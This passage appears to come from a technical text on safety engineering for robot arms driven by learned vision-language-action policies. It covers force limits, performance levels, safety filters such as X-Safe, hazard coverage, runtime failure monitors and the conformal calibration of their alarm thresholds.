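Where people have to work within the separation distance, the arm can move slowly and softly enough that a collision does no injury. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives an idealised formula, which assumes that the energy of the impact goes into compressing the body part like a spring:

F = v·√(kM), where 1/M = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

If the contact between a robot arm and a worker's hand is modelled as an ideal spring, the peak force is F = v√(Mk), where v is the speed of approach, k is the stiffness of the contact and M is the reduced mass of the hand and the moving part of the arm, m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). With invented values of 1 kg for the hand, 9 kg for the moving part of the arm and 40,000 N/m for the stiffness, M is 0.9 kg and the force is 190 newtons at 1 m/s. If the hand can bear 140 newtons, the arm may move at up to 0.74 m/s. If the hand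 is resting against the table and can't recoil, M rises to 9 kg and the limit drops to 0.23 m/s. Padding reduces the force by lowering k. Engineers still have to measure real contacts, because hands are not ideal springs.

Pressure needs its own limit, because the same force does more damage on a smaller area. A force of 140 newtons produces 14 newtons per cm² when spread over 10 cm² of padding, but 7,000 newtons per cm² on the edge of a metal part 20 mm long and 0.1 mm wide. A force limit that protects workers from the arm may therefore not protect them from a part it is holding.

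### How reliable the stop has to be

According to *Towards safety4.0*, *ISO 13849-1* covers the design of the parts of a control system that carry out safety functions, and *ISO 13849-2* covers how to validate them. *ISO 13849-1* grades safety functions into five *performance levels*, from a to e, by how often they may fail dangerously, meaning that they would not work when needed. At level d, a common requirement for robots, the rate is between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours.

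If fifty arms run day and night, one of their stops will fail dangerously every 2.3 to 23 years on average. A failed stop hurts someone only if the arm also moves toward a person before anyone notices the fault, so quick detection matters too. A stop that fails once in a million hours and stays broken for 100 hours is unavailable one ten-thousandth of the time. The previous chapter's estimate of one strike in ten million hours uses that figure.

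Engineers calculate a performance level from the failure rates of components such as relays and processors, from duplicate channels, and from self-tests. They have no comparable failure rates for wrong movements by a neural network, so they can't calculate a performance level for a learned policy. A high performance level also doesn't show that a safety function protects the right space. For example, a scanner rated at level d will miss a kneeling worker if its beam passes over the worker's head.

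### Aviation's version: run-time assurance

Aircraft engineers use a related arrangement called *run-time assurance*, in which a trusted monitor can take control from an untrusted controller and hand it to a trusted backup. A well-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. The standard practice *ASTM F3269* applies run-time assurance to aircraft functions that are too complex to assure by the usual methods.

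For example, a drone might inspect a bridge using a learned controller while a monitor compares its position and speed with a boundary around the bridge. The backup is a simple program that brakes and backs away. The monitor has to switch to the backup while there is still enough room to brake. The arm in the separation example covers 0.1 m while the system reacts and 0.2 m while the arm brakes, so the switch has to happen at least 0.3 m before the limit. Speed and separation monitoring is a simple case of the same idea, with a scanner as the monitor's sensor and braking as the backup.

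The safety argument can rest on the trusted part only under certain conditions:

| Condition | How the loading cell could violate it |
|---|---|
| Every command to the motors passes through the trusted part. | A maintenance setting connects the policy directly to the motors. |
| The monitor's inputs are trustworthy. | The monitor takes the worker's position from the policy's own camera software. |
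| The switch happens early enough. | Worn brakes need more distance than the monitor allows for. |
| The backup works from every state in which it may have to take over. | Hard braking makes the gripper drop a heavy part near the worker. |
| The trusted part always meets its deadline. | The monitor shares a computer with the policy and has to wait for it. |

Average speed is poor evidence for the last condition. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* notes that a 99th-percentile delay below the deadline is not a hard guarantee. At 100 control cycles a second, one cycle could still be late every second. Engineers need a proven upper limit on the delay, or a backup that takes over in time when the policy misses its deadline.

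A robot arm usually has an easier backup than an aircraft because it can stop where it is, but a humanoid may not be able to. If a two-legged robot loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", safety engineer Michele Silva said in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. A humanoid therefore needs a more carefully chosen safe response than cutting the power.

Nvidia announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and stops the robot only when conditions are unsafe. Nvidia executive Amit Goel said the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often. This exchange could avoid many unnecessary stops, but engineers must also prove that wrong information from the policy's side cannot cancel a stop.

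### Filters that correct the policy's commands

Stopping the arm interrupts its work, so researchers have developed *safety filters*, which change a dangerous command and let the robot carry on. One common type uses a *control barrier function*. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe, such as the distance to a forbidden zone. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

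dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant, and picks the allowed command closest to the policy's own. Suppose h is the distance in metres and α is 2 per second. A gripper 0.5 m from the zone may approach at up to 1 m/s, but at 0.1 m it may approach at only 0.2 m/s. Moving away or sideways is always allowed. In theory, the gripper never enters the zone.

This result assumes that the arm can do what the filter commands. Slowing down along this curve from 1 m/s takes a deceleration of 2 m/s², so an arm limited to 1.2 m/s² may cross the boundary. The result also assumes that the filter knows how the hazard moves. If a person walks towards the gripper at 1.6 m/s, the formula requires the arm to start retreating at a distance of 0.8 m, but a wall behind the arm may block its retreat. Engineers therefore have to prove that from every safe state there is a command that keeps the robot safe. Beaudin,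 Krasowski and colleagues point out in *X-Safe* (2026) that many filters for robot arms use "candidate" barrier functions without this proof, so they give no formal guarantee.

The filter also has to cover the right parts of the robot, since an elbow can hit someone while the gripper keeps its distance. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) compares filtering for the gripper alone with filtering for several links of the arm, in simulation. The benchmark counts any disturbance of the hazard object as a collision, even if the robot never touches it. With moving hazards, 82 percent of the episodes with a collision involved contact with the robot without the filter, and 48 percent did with it. The filter evidently prevents contacts more readily than other disturbances.

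Some tasks require the robot to enter the zone that the filter protects. In the hazard-avoidance tasks of *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), objects near a stove or candle were already in the danger zone in at least 42 of 50 starting positions per task. In a pilot, having the robot withdraw from the hazard left success on one task at 48 percent but cut it on another from 48 to 8 percent. The second task's hazard score improved only because the robot so often failed to finish.

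*Reachability analysis* computes every position that the arm could reach in the next moment, allowing for errors in the model, and permits a motion only if all of these positions are free. The same method works for people. Someone who walks at no more than 1.6 m/s stays within 0.8 m of their starting point for half a second, which is the S_h term again. The guarantee holds if the error limits are right and the system has data on every obstacle. To keep the computation fast, engineers often simplify the arm's shape and motion and add generous margins, which can put objects in a crowded bin out of reach.

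### X-Safe and what its guarantee covers

X-Safe, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses *action masking*, which restricts the policy to a set of allowed actions. It works in a space where each axis is the angle of one joint and a single point describes the pose of the whole arm. The program samples 1,024 poses near the current one and checks each for collisions in a simulated copy of the scene. If too many of them collide, it cuts off the part of the sampled region where they lie and samples again, up to 12 times.

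The program then shortens the policy's action in proportion to the free space in that direction. Suppose the arm can turn a joint by at most 0.015 radians in one step, and the free region ends after 0.006. Every action in that direction shrinks to 40 percent of its original size, so 0.010 becomes 0.004, and 0.005, which was already safe, becomes 0.002. The arm therefore slows down near obstacles. If the program can't find a region that passes its test, a fallback moves the arm towards the middle of the best region it has.

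Beaudin and colleagues compared X-Safe with RAIL, a filter based on reachability, on a simulated arm that picks a can out of a cluttered bin:

| | No filter | RAIL | X-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 73.3% | 53.2% | 66.4% |
| Time steps in collision | 31.3% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Time steps with a changed action | none | 22.5% | 54.2% |

The paper's text gives 0.02 percent for X-Safe's collisions, which makes little difference to the comparison. The fallback was used in only about 4 percent of steps, but when the team replaced it with a simple stop, success dropped from 66 to 44 percent because the arm got stuck beside obstacles.

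On a real arm, the team placed an obstacle in the policy's usual path. Without the X-Safe filter, the arm hit something in all 25 runs but still completed the task in 52 percent of them. With the filter, it had no collisions in 25 runs and completed the task in 44 percent, though successful runs took almost twice as long. By the formula for clean test records, 25 runs without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 11 percent.

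For each region that passes the test, the formal guarantee is 99.5 percent confidence that no more than 2 percent of the region's volume is in collision. For a chunk of eight actions, the confidence that this holds for every region falls to 96 percent, and even then a collision is not ruled out. To convert volume into a chance of collision, Beaudin and colleagues assume that actions are spread evenly over the region. They call this reasonable and add samples around the intended motion as a precaution. But imitation policies tend to repeat the same paths, and this one's usual path led straight into the obstacle. It is also unclear how well the assumption would hold for other policies and tasks.

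A two percent limit would be very weak beside a person, because at ten steps a second it would allow one step in collision every five seconds on average. The method also assumes known objects that hardly move, and the team leaves working around people to future research. In the loading cell, X-Safe could keep the arm from hitting the cutting machine, but the worker would still need the scanner and the stop.

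### Filters that are themselves learned

Writing a barrier function by hand is hard when the hazard is a spill or a tangle of cable. Researchers therefore train networks to estimate the safety margin, the robot's motion, or both. *BarrierFormer* (2026) trains a transformer to estimate both and tests it on a simulated point mass, car and small drone. These systems have far fewer moving parts than an arm, and none of them handles objects.

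The filter's mathematics is unchanged, but h is now an estimate. If the network overstates the distance to a hazard by 5 cm, the filter will let the robot come 5 cm too close. Engineers can add a margin for errors they have measured, but they would need to know the largest error in any state the robot might reach, which test scenes don't provide. The estimate is likely to be worst in unfamiliar scenes, where the policy also goes wrong most often, so the filter and the policy may fail together.

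A learned safety filter needs training examples of unsafe behaviour. Developers usually collect these in simulation, so errors in how the simulator models friction and contact carry over to the filter. A safety case can use a learned filter as an additional layer of protection, with test results showing how much it helps. If the filter is the only barrier against a hazard, the safety argument has the same weakness as one that relies on the learned policy.

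### Counting the hazards that still depend on the policy

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* proposes a simple measure of how far a safety case relies on the policy:

coverage = (critical hazards with a barrier independent of the policy) / (all critical hazards)

For the loading arm, the count looks like this:

| Hazard | Barrier independent of the policy | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Arm strikes worker | Separation monitoring, with speed and force limits for contact | Yes |
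| Hand caught in gripper | Force limit on the gripper's drive | Yes |
| Badly seated part thrown out | Seating sensor and interlock in the clamp | Yes |
| Part dropped on worker | No barrier with adequate evidence | No |
| Sharp part swung at face height | No barrier | No |

Coverage is three out of five rows, or 60 percent. The safety case outline proposed keeping the gripper above a table with a raised rim to contain dropped parts. But a part that slips out at a height of 0.5 m while moving at 1 m/s travels another 0.3 m before it lands, so it can clear the rim. For now, the worker's safety from dropped parts depends on the policy gripping them well. The row would count as covered if the engineers kept the gripper further inside the rim and the parts stayed on the table in repeated drop tests.

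The sharp part needs a different solution, because the danger comes from how the policy holds it. One option is a checkpoint near the tray, low enough to be clear of the worker's face. Light beams there would detect whether the long end points up, and a separate controller would stop the arm if it did. This works like the seating sensor in the clamp. It only helps if the arm can't go around the checkpoint and the part can't turn in the gripper after passing it.

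The percentage is easy to manipulate. If someone splits "arm strikes worker" into separate hazards for the head, body and hands, coverage rises from 60 to 71 percent without any change to the cell. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* warns that the figure does not measure the remaining risk, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensors and timing. The list of uncovered hazards is more useful because it shows which evidence the engineers have to renew after retraining the policy, in this case the evidence for the dropped part and the sharp part. If they move the scanner, they have to recheck the claim that the arm won't strike the worker.

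### Should safety be outside the policy or trained into it?

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for separate safety components around foundation models, the large pretrained networks that VLAs build on. One component rejects unsuitable plans, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Another limits the commands to the motors, and no command can bypass it. The paper's main objection to relying on training is that it leaves nothing between a wrong decision and the motors. Real-world data also contain few catastrophic failures, so a policy has little chance to learn about them. Engineers can test and replace a separate component without retraining the whole system.

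Some people propose building safety into the policy itself by making it a goal from pretraining onwards. They point to methods that have changed the behaviour of language models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kim, Chen and colleagues accept that this approach improves typical behaviour but consider it insufficient.

The experiments with filters suggest another reason to train for safety. A filter can push the robot into situations its training didn't prepare it for. In the failed hardware runs with X-Safe, the policy kept steering towards the obstacle and the fallback kept steering away from it, so the arm moved back and forth without finishing. Beaudin and colleagues suggest training the policy with the filter in place.

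Some hazards are difficult to handle from outside the learned policy. Kim, Chen and colleagues describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A rule against hot objects near children could make the robot stop with the pan still in its hand. They propose enlarging the forbidden zone around the child from 0.3 to 1.0 m and letting the robot put the pan down further away. Enforcing the 1.0 m distance is a conventional control problem, but recognising that the pan is hot and that the small person is a child probably requires another learned model. They acknowledge that such models may share training data with the policy and make the same mistakes.

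The choice therefore depends on whether a simple sensor can measure the danger. If measuring distance, speed or force is enough, an external limit is much easier to justify than training, because developers have to retest the effect of training after every update. But when a robot hands someone a knife, no limit on distance or speed can ensure that it offers the handle first. Both the policy and an external checker have to recognise the handle. A separate checker still helps if it makes different mistakes from the policy, but the safety case has to show how often both are wrong at once.

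## How runtime monitors detect that a policy is failing

A *runtime monitor* is software that scores a running policy and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Designers almost always build these monitors to predict task failure, so a safety case must first establish how many hazards they would also catch.

The *detection rate* is the share of failed rollouts on which the monitor raises an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of rollouts that would have succeeded on which the monitor raises an alarm. Because failures are usually rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the loading arm fails once in 100 cycles, and its monitor detects 90 percent of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In 1,000 cycles, the monitor raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. The alarm also has to come early enough, which neither rate measures.

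Monitors differ mainly in the signal they use:

| Signal | Input and score | Extra computing | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | How unusual the camera images or the policy's internal features are | Low | A familiar scene in which the policy acts wrongly |
| Disagreement between planned actions | How much several sampled chunks, or two successive ones, differ | Almost none for one chunk, high for hundreds | A wrong action that the policy plans consistently |
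| Learned probe | A small network's estimate of failure from the VLA's internal features | Low | Failures unlike those in its training data |
| Judged progress | A vision-language model's answer about recent images | High | Fast events, and errors that are hard to see |
| Predicted next state | The gap between what a world model predicts and what happens | High | Harm that the model predicts correctly |

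### Distance from the training data

A policy is more likely to fail in scenes unlike those it learned from. To detect such scenes, monitors usually compare the *features* of new images with those of training images. Features are the numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its output. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because a small change in light alters every pixel.

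Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use the features just before a VLA's final layer. They run the fine-tuning data through the network once and record the mean μ and the covariance Σ of the features. During a rollout, they score a new feature vector f by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This measure, d², accounts for features that normally change together. For example, if two features have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a standard deviation of 1, d² is about 1 when both are one unit above average. It is 20 when one is a unit above and the other a unit below, although neither value is unusual by itself. The VLAs in the study start each action from random numbers, which also affect the features, so the monitor always uses the same random numbers when it computes them.

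*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) introduced FIPER, a monitor that uses two networks to measure how unfamiliar a scene is. The first network has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on successful rollouts. The two outputs nearly match on a familiar scene but usually differ on an unfamiliar one, and the size of the difference is the score.

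*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a framework that can use many different scores to detect failures. Its best score comes from a network that learns to turn the features of successful demonstrations into random noise. The network turns familiar features into vectors of about the length expected of such noise, while unfamiliar features tend to produce longer ones. Computing this score takes 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step.

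All three methods are limited because an unfamiliar scene does not always lead to failure. A new tablecloth, for example, may leave the policy's actions unchanged. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li et al., 2026) compared distance scores on OpenVLA, a VLA that completed 51 percent of its simulated rollouts. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failed rollouts that raise an alarm and the share of successful rollouts that don't. Guessing gives 50 percent. The Mahalanobis distance reached 67 percent on tasks the monitors had data for, but 51 percent on tasks they had no data for. The FAIL-Detect score fell from 66 to 55 percent.

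A distance score can also depend on the wrong information. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. In the loading cell, such a score might miss a hand in the tray if the gripper opened and closed at the usual times.

### Disagreement between planned actions

A policy that is about to fail often keeps changing its plan. Sentinel, a monitor Agia and colleagues presented in 2024, detects this by comparing successive plans. If a policy predicts a chunk of 16 actions and the robot carries out eight, the remaining eight cover the same moments as the first eight of the next chunk. Sentinel samples many chunks each time and measures how much the two sets of overlapping actions differ. It adds up these differences over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total is too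 high.

When Xu and colleagues reproduced the method with 256 sampled chunks, it needed 1.45 seconds of computation per step, about 40 times as long as their own score. In their simulations, Sentinel's alarms also typically came after a successful rollout would have finished. Römer and colleagues explain part of the delay by noting that failed rollouts usually last longer, so a running total often becomes high simply because the robot has not finished.

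Seligmann and colleagues make the comparison with much less computation by using only the chunks the policy already produces. They divide the difference between the old and new planned positions by the distance the gripper moves during the overlap. If two plans differ by 2 cm while the gripper travels 10 cm, the score along that axis is 0.2. If the gripper moves only 1 cm, as in a careful insertion, the same difference gives a score of 2. Computing this score and the Mahalanobis distance adds a total of 1 to 3 milliseconds to each run of the policy.

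Good policies also change their plans sometimes, so the monitor smooths the score by giving each new value a weight of 10 percent. This smoothing delays alarms. If disagreement jumps from zero to twice the threshold and stays there, the smoothed score passes the threshold only at the seventh update. For a loading arm whose policy runs every 0.8 seconds, that takes 5.6 seconds.

FIPER instead looks at the spread of plans at a single moment. Variance would be misleading here, because a policy may have two good ways past a bottle. FIPER divides the space into cells, counts how many sampled gripper positions fall into each, and computes the *entropy*:

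E = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in cell i. If half of 32 samples lie in one cell left of the bottle and half in one on the right, the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits, even if the variance is the same. FIPER adds up the entropy over the chunk and over a window of recent steps. It raises an alarm only if the scene is unfamiliar as well.

Monitors that rely on entropy or plan changes miss failures in which the policy is confident but wrong. Seligmann and colleagues give the examples of a robot that confidently stops and one that ignores its instruction. A gripper that closes smoothly on a grey glove would be another example.

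### Probes trained on successes and failures

The monitors described so far need no examples of failure. SAFE, a 2025 monitor for VLAs, learns from both successful and failed rollouts. It trains a small network on labeled rollouts to predict success or failure from the VLA's internal features at each step. This *probe* can pick up patterns that a general measure of unfamiliarity misses. It also adds very little computation, because the VLA has already produced the features.

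Labelling whole rollouts creates a problem. If an arm grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE's training labels the correct grasp as part of a failure too. Park and colleagues train their probe, Hide-and-Seek, without assuming that every step in a failed rollout is bad. For each pair of rollouts, the training penalty is

max(0, m − highest score in the failed rollout + highest score in the successful one)

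where m is a margin. With m = 0.5 and highest scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.2. Training lowers it by widening the gap. A second penalty encourages scores to stay high after their sharpest rise in a failed rollout, which tends to be near the moment when things went wrong.

Park and colleagues tested the method with three vision-language-action models, in simulation and on a real arm. Its balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier probe. Training a probe still requires failed rollouts, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. The collected failures may also omit the kinds that injure people.

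### Judging progress and predicting what comes next

A *vision-language model*, which answers questions about images, can judge whether the robot is doing its task correctly. Sentinel uses one as a second monitor and asks it about video of the rollout. This can catch a robot that confidently puts the wrong part in the clamp, which a comparison of action chunks would miss. The same model could check for safety hazards, such as a hand in the tray.

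The main drawback of monitors based on vision-language models is that they are slow. Park and colleagues report that their probe is more than 2,000 times as fast as one such monitor and 13.1 percent more accurate. If a monitor took three seconds to answer, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 75 cm before the answer arrived. According to Römer and colleagues, vision-language models also tend to detect an error only once it is visible. They suit checks that don't need a fast answer, such as whether the clamp holds the right part before the machine starts.

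A *world model* predicts what the robot's sensors will show next, given the current observation and the planned action. The simplest monitor that uses a world model scores the difference between the predicted and actual readings. If the model predicts that the part will rise with the gripper but the part stays in the tray, the score goes up. Seligmann and colleagues note that such monitors need an additional trained model, and that they use a lot of computation and are noisy when they work with camera images.

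A monitor that compares a world model's predictions with later observations detects a sudden event too late, because it needs an observation from after the event. It can also miss harm that the model predicts accurately. If the model correctly predicts that a blade will cross someone's arm, the difference between prediction and observation stays small. A monitor can instead judge the predicted future itself. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier system that predicts future features with a world model and passes them to a failure classifier. This could give more warning, but the classifier needs examples of failure.

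### How well the monitors perform

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on 1,540 rollouts of five tasks. In simulation, the robots sorted blocks, stacked them and pushed a T-shaped object. Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair under a table. The monitor had many failures to detect, partly because the team varied object sizes, target positions and starting positions.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average alarm time, as share of the longest rollout |
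|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, both scores high, looser threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| FIPER, both scores high, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| FIPER, either score high, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| FIPER, either score high, looser threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Sentinel's comparison of chunks, with a recent window instead of a running total | 52% | 17% | 42% |

The monitor in the bottom FIPER row detects every failure by raising an alarm on almost every rollout. Römer and colleagues suggest that an alarm triggered by either score alone could suit settings where failures endanger people. But at 120 cycles an hour, a 57 percent false-alarm rate would produce more than 60 false alarms an hour.

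The table gives each task equal weight, although the number of test rollouts per task ranged from 20 to 800. On the pretzel task, FIPER detected all ten failures, including two in which the twisted rope sprang back after the robot put it down. With only ten failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the share it would miss is still 26 percent. The team also chose the threshold type and window length that worked best on the test rollouts, so a developer should expect somewhat worse results in a new cell.

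Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failures on four simulated tasks, with up to 2,000 test rollouts each. They also tested a real two-armed robot on folding a towel and wiping up a spill, with up to 50 rollouts per setting. The best score in each setting averaged about 76 percent balanced accuracy in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. A developer has to choose a score beforehand and could easily do worse. When the monitor worked, the alarm often matched a visible event, such as a nut slipping from the gripper. Such an alarm is useful for diagnosis but may come too late to prevent the drop.

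Seligmann and colleagues ran two VLAs on six real tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts for each combination. Their main results use the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a monitor separates failures from successes over all possible thresholds. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of failures detected, and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitor VLA-FAIL scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with X-VLA, and between 0.63 and 0.96 with the larger π0.5. An engineer still has to pick one threshold and measure its false-alarm rate.

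The best signal also depends on the policy. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus, Sentinel's comparison of sampled chunks averaged 1.00 with X-VLA, compared with 0.96 for the low-compute comparison. With π0.5, Sentinel's comparison averaged 0.45 and the low-compute comparison averaged 0.75. Combining signals does not always help. On a real block task with π0.5, the low-compute comparison scored 0.95 alone and 0.81 with the distance score added. A company that changes its policy therefore needs to test its monitor again, even if the task and the robot stay the same.

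### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

The score at which a monitor should raise an alarm is not obvious, because a squared distance of 40 has no fixed meaning. *Conformal prediction* sets a threshold from past scores so that a stated error rate holds on average for similar new cases. For a constant threshold, the steps are:

1. Collect n successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor.
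2. Record the highest score in each rollout.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. For a target false-alarm rate α, use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 50 rollouts and a 5 percent false-alarm target, the threshold's rank is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions before, between and after the 50 old scores. Two of these positions are above the 49th score, so the average false-alarm rate is 2/51, or 3.9 percent.

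The method uses each rollout's highest score because an alarm at any step interrupts the rollout. If a monitor instead allowed a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm during the rollout would be 92 percent. Real scores change gradually and are not independent, so the problem is smaller in practice. FIPER's looser threshold treats steps separately in this way and has no guarantee.

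Scores often follow a pattern during a task, such as rising whenever the gripper touches something. A *conformal band* accounts for this with a threshold that changes over time. Engineers average the scores at each moment across some of the successful rollouts, then use the remaining successful rollouts to find how far a whole rollout usually rises above that average. The guarantee still holds for the whole rollout. The band works less well when rollouts differ a lot in length, so Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold.

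Calibrating a monitor to a 5 percent false-alarm target requires at least 19 successful rollouts, and a 1 percent target requires at least 99. Römer and colleagues used ten for each real task, which under the constant-threshold rule is too few for any target below 9.1 percent.

#### An average over calibration sets

The 3.9 percent is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that engineers might have collected. A factory uses only one set. If its rollouts happened to have low scores, the threshold will be too low, and the extra false alarms will continue until someone recalibrates the monitor. For a true false-alarm rate p, the chance of getting a threshold that low or lower is the chance that at most one of the 50 scores falls in the top share p:

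(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹

At p = 9 percent this comes to 5.3 percent, so about one calibration set in twenty gives a true false-alarm rate above 9 percent, nearly twice the target.

Engineers who want more certainty about their monitor's false-alarm rate can collect 59 successful rollouts and use the highest score among them as the threshold. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5 percent is then 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. With a higher threshold, however, the monitor will detect fewer failures.

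### What the false-alarm guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies only to successful rollouts. With conformal prediction, a monitor that gave each rollout a random score would still average 3.9 percent false alarms, but it would miss about 96 percent of failures. Römer and colleagues state this limit. Their proof concerns FIPER's ability to recognise successes, and a similar proof for failures would need data about failures.

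The conformal band's false-alarm guarantee also requires new rollouts to come from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. In the FIPER study, Römer and colleagues found that the band's false-alarm rate averaged 16 percent across targets between 1 and 10 percent. Most test rollouts used changed objects or positions, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The researchers also trained one of their networks on the successful rollouts they used for calibration, which can make the calibration scores too low.

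Larger changes can make a threshold useless. Xu and colleagues set thresholds using ordinary towels and starting positions, then gave the real robot a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula, or a green towel when it had trained on white and grey ones. Some monitors raised an alarm on almost every successful rollout. The team suggests that many of these successes were slow and jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm, but an operator who saw the arm finish the task would probably still consider the alarms false.

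New lighting, a different batch of parts or a retrained policy can have the same effect in the loading cell. Retraining is easy to overlook because the cell looks unchanged. But the new policy computes different features, so a threshold set using the old ones may no longer be valid. The engineers have to collect another set of successful rollouts and calculate a new threshold.

### Putting a limit on missed failures

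Conformal prediction can limit missed failures if engineers calibrate it on failed rollouts. With 50 such rollouts and a target of missing at most 5 percent of failures, they take the highest score from each rollout and use the second-lowest of these 50 scores as the alarm threshold. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a score reaches the threshold, so it misses a similar new failure on average 2/51 of the time, or 3.9 percent.

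Setting the threshold to catch failures leaves the false alarm rate uncontrolled. If a few failures look much like successes, a threshold low enough to catch them may also flag most successes. Keeping both missed failures and false alarms low requires a score that separates failed rollouts from successful ones well.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds are another option, which Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) used in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. The developer chooses a probability distribution P over possible monitors before seeing the data. Training then produces a new distribution Q, which favours the monitors that work well. In a standard form of the bound, with n independent failed rollouts and probability at least 1 − δ,

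true miss rate ≤ miss rate in training + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

Both miss rates are averages over monitors drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far training has moved Q from P. If KL is 10 and δ is 5 percent, the square-root term adds 9.3 percentage points to the miss rate in training with 1,000 failed rollouts, and 28 points with 100. Developers can calculate the same kind of bound for false alarms.

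Either approach needs examples of the failures the monitor is meant to detect. A robot maker can safely collect 50 rollouts in which the arm fails to pick up a part, but it has to stage collisions with workers, using a dummy or a simulation. The limit on missed failures then holds only for events like the staged ones. If the dummy always stands upright, for example, the limit doesn't cover collisions with a kneeling worker.

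### Calibrating for changed conditions

Engineers can also change the conditions deliberately before setting the threshold. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this for the SAFE probe. The team adds distracting objects to a scene, rewords the instruction or does both, then reruns the policy. In simulation, the rewordings keep the same meaning, for example by replacing "pick up" with "lift". The team adds the new rollouts to both the probe's training data and the data used to set its threshold.

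SAFECAST outperformed SAFE in simulation and on a real arm. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number with a maximum of 1. On the real arm, average F1 rose from 0.41 with SAFE to 0.54 with SAFECAST for the policy π0, and from 0.75 to 0.81 for the related policy π0-FAST. In simulation, varying both images and instructions worked better than varying only one. A probe trained in simulation, with its threshold set from real rollouts, did better than one trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real data.

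Always predicting failure gives an F1 of 0.73 with π0 on the real arm, because about 58 percent of those rollouts failed. This rule scores higher than SAFECAST, although it can't help an operator decide when to step in. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST beats the rule's score of 0.77. SAFECAST's scores are also hard to apply in a factory, because they are averaged over false-alarm targets from 10 to 90 percent, and few operators would accept the upper half of that range.

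Rajaprakash and colleagues say that SAFECAST brings the calibration data closer to real use but does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. For example, if engineers calibrate with extra objects and the factory then installs brighter lamps, the engineers have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

Xu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each known condition, based on successful rollouts in that condition. The loading arm could have one threshold for dry parts and another for oily ones, as long as a sensor or a worker can reliably tell them apart. This works well when the list of conditions is short, but it does not help with a change that nobody has listed or noticed.

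### How monitors in cars and aircraft differ

A forward-collision monitor in a car checks for one named hazard. It estimates the distance to an obstacle and the closing speed, and compares them with what the brakes can do. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 7.5 m/s² needs 15 m to stop, so if a stationary obstacle is 30 m ahead, the car has one second before it must start braking. A ground-proximity warning in an airliner uses height and rate of descent to warn of a collision with terrain. Run-time assurance also compares measured quantities with a stated limit.

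In automotive practice, engineers can derive a monitor's threshold from the time needed to prevent harm, define a missed alarm exactly, and stage the event on a test track. A task-failure monitor's threshold comes from the scores of earlier successes. It might be the 49th smallest score, which is unrelated to how long the arm takes to stop or how close a person is.

A monitor is easier to test when the hazard it must detect has been named. A car may rely on a learned detector that sometimes fails to recognise pedestrians, but its makers can count how often it misses one at a given distance. With a robot monitor that reports "unusual features", an assessor first has to work out which of those features, if any, belong to a dangerous situation.

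The closest automotive counterpart to a distance score is a check that the car is still within its operational design domain (ODD). That check can compare conditions such as rainfall or road type with stated limits. A distance score may react to conditions that no one listed, such as a sleeve over the gripper, oil on the camera lens or a new kind of tray, so it is useful for finding triggering conditions that the engineers had not thought of. For conditions already in the loading arm's ODD table, such as light level or camera position, a direct measurement gives a clearer answer.

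### Which of the loading arm's hazards a monitor would catch

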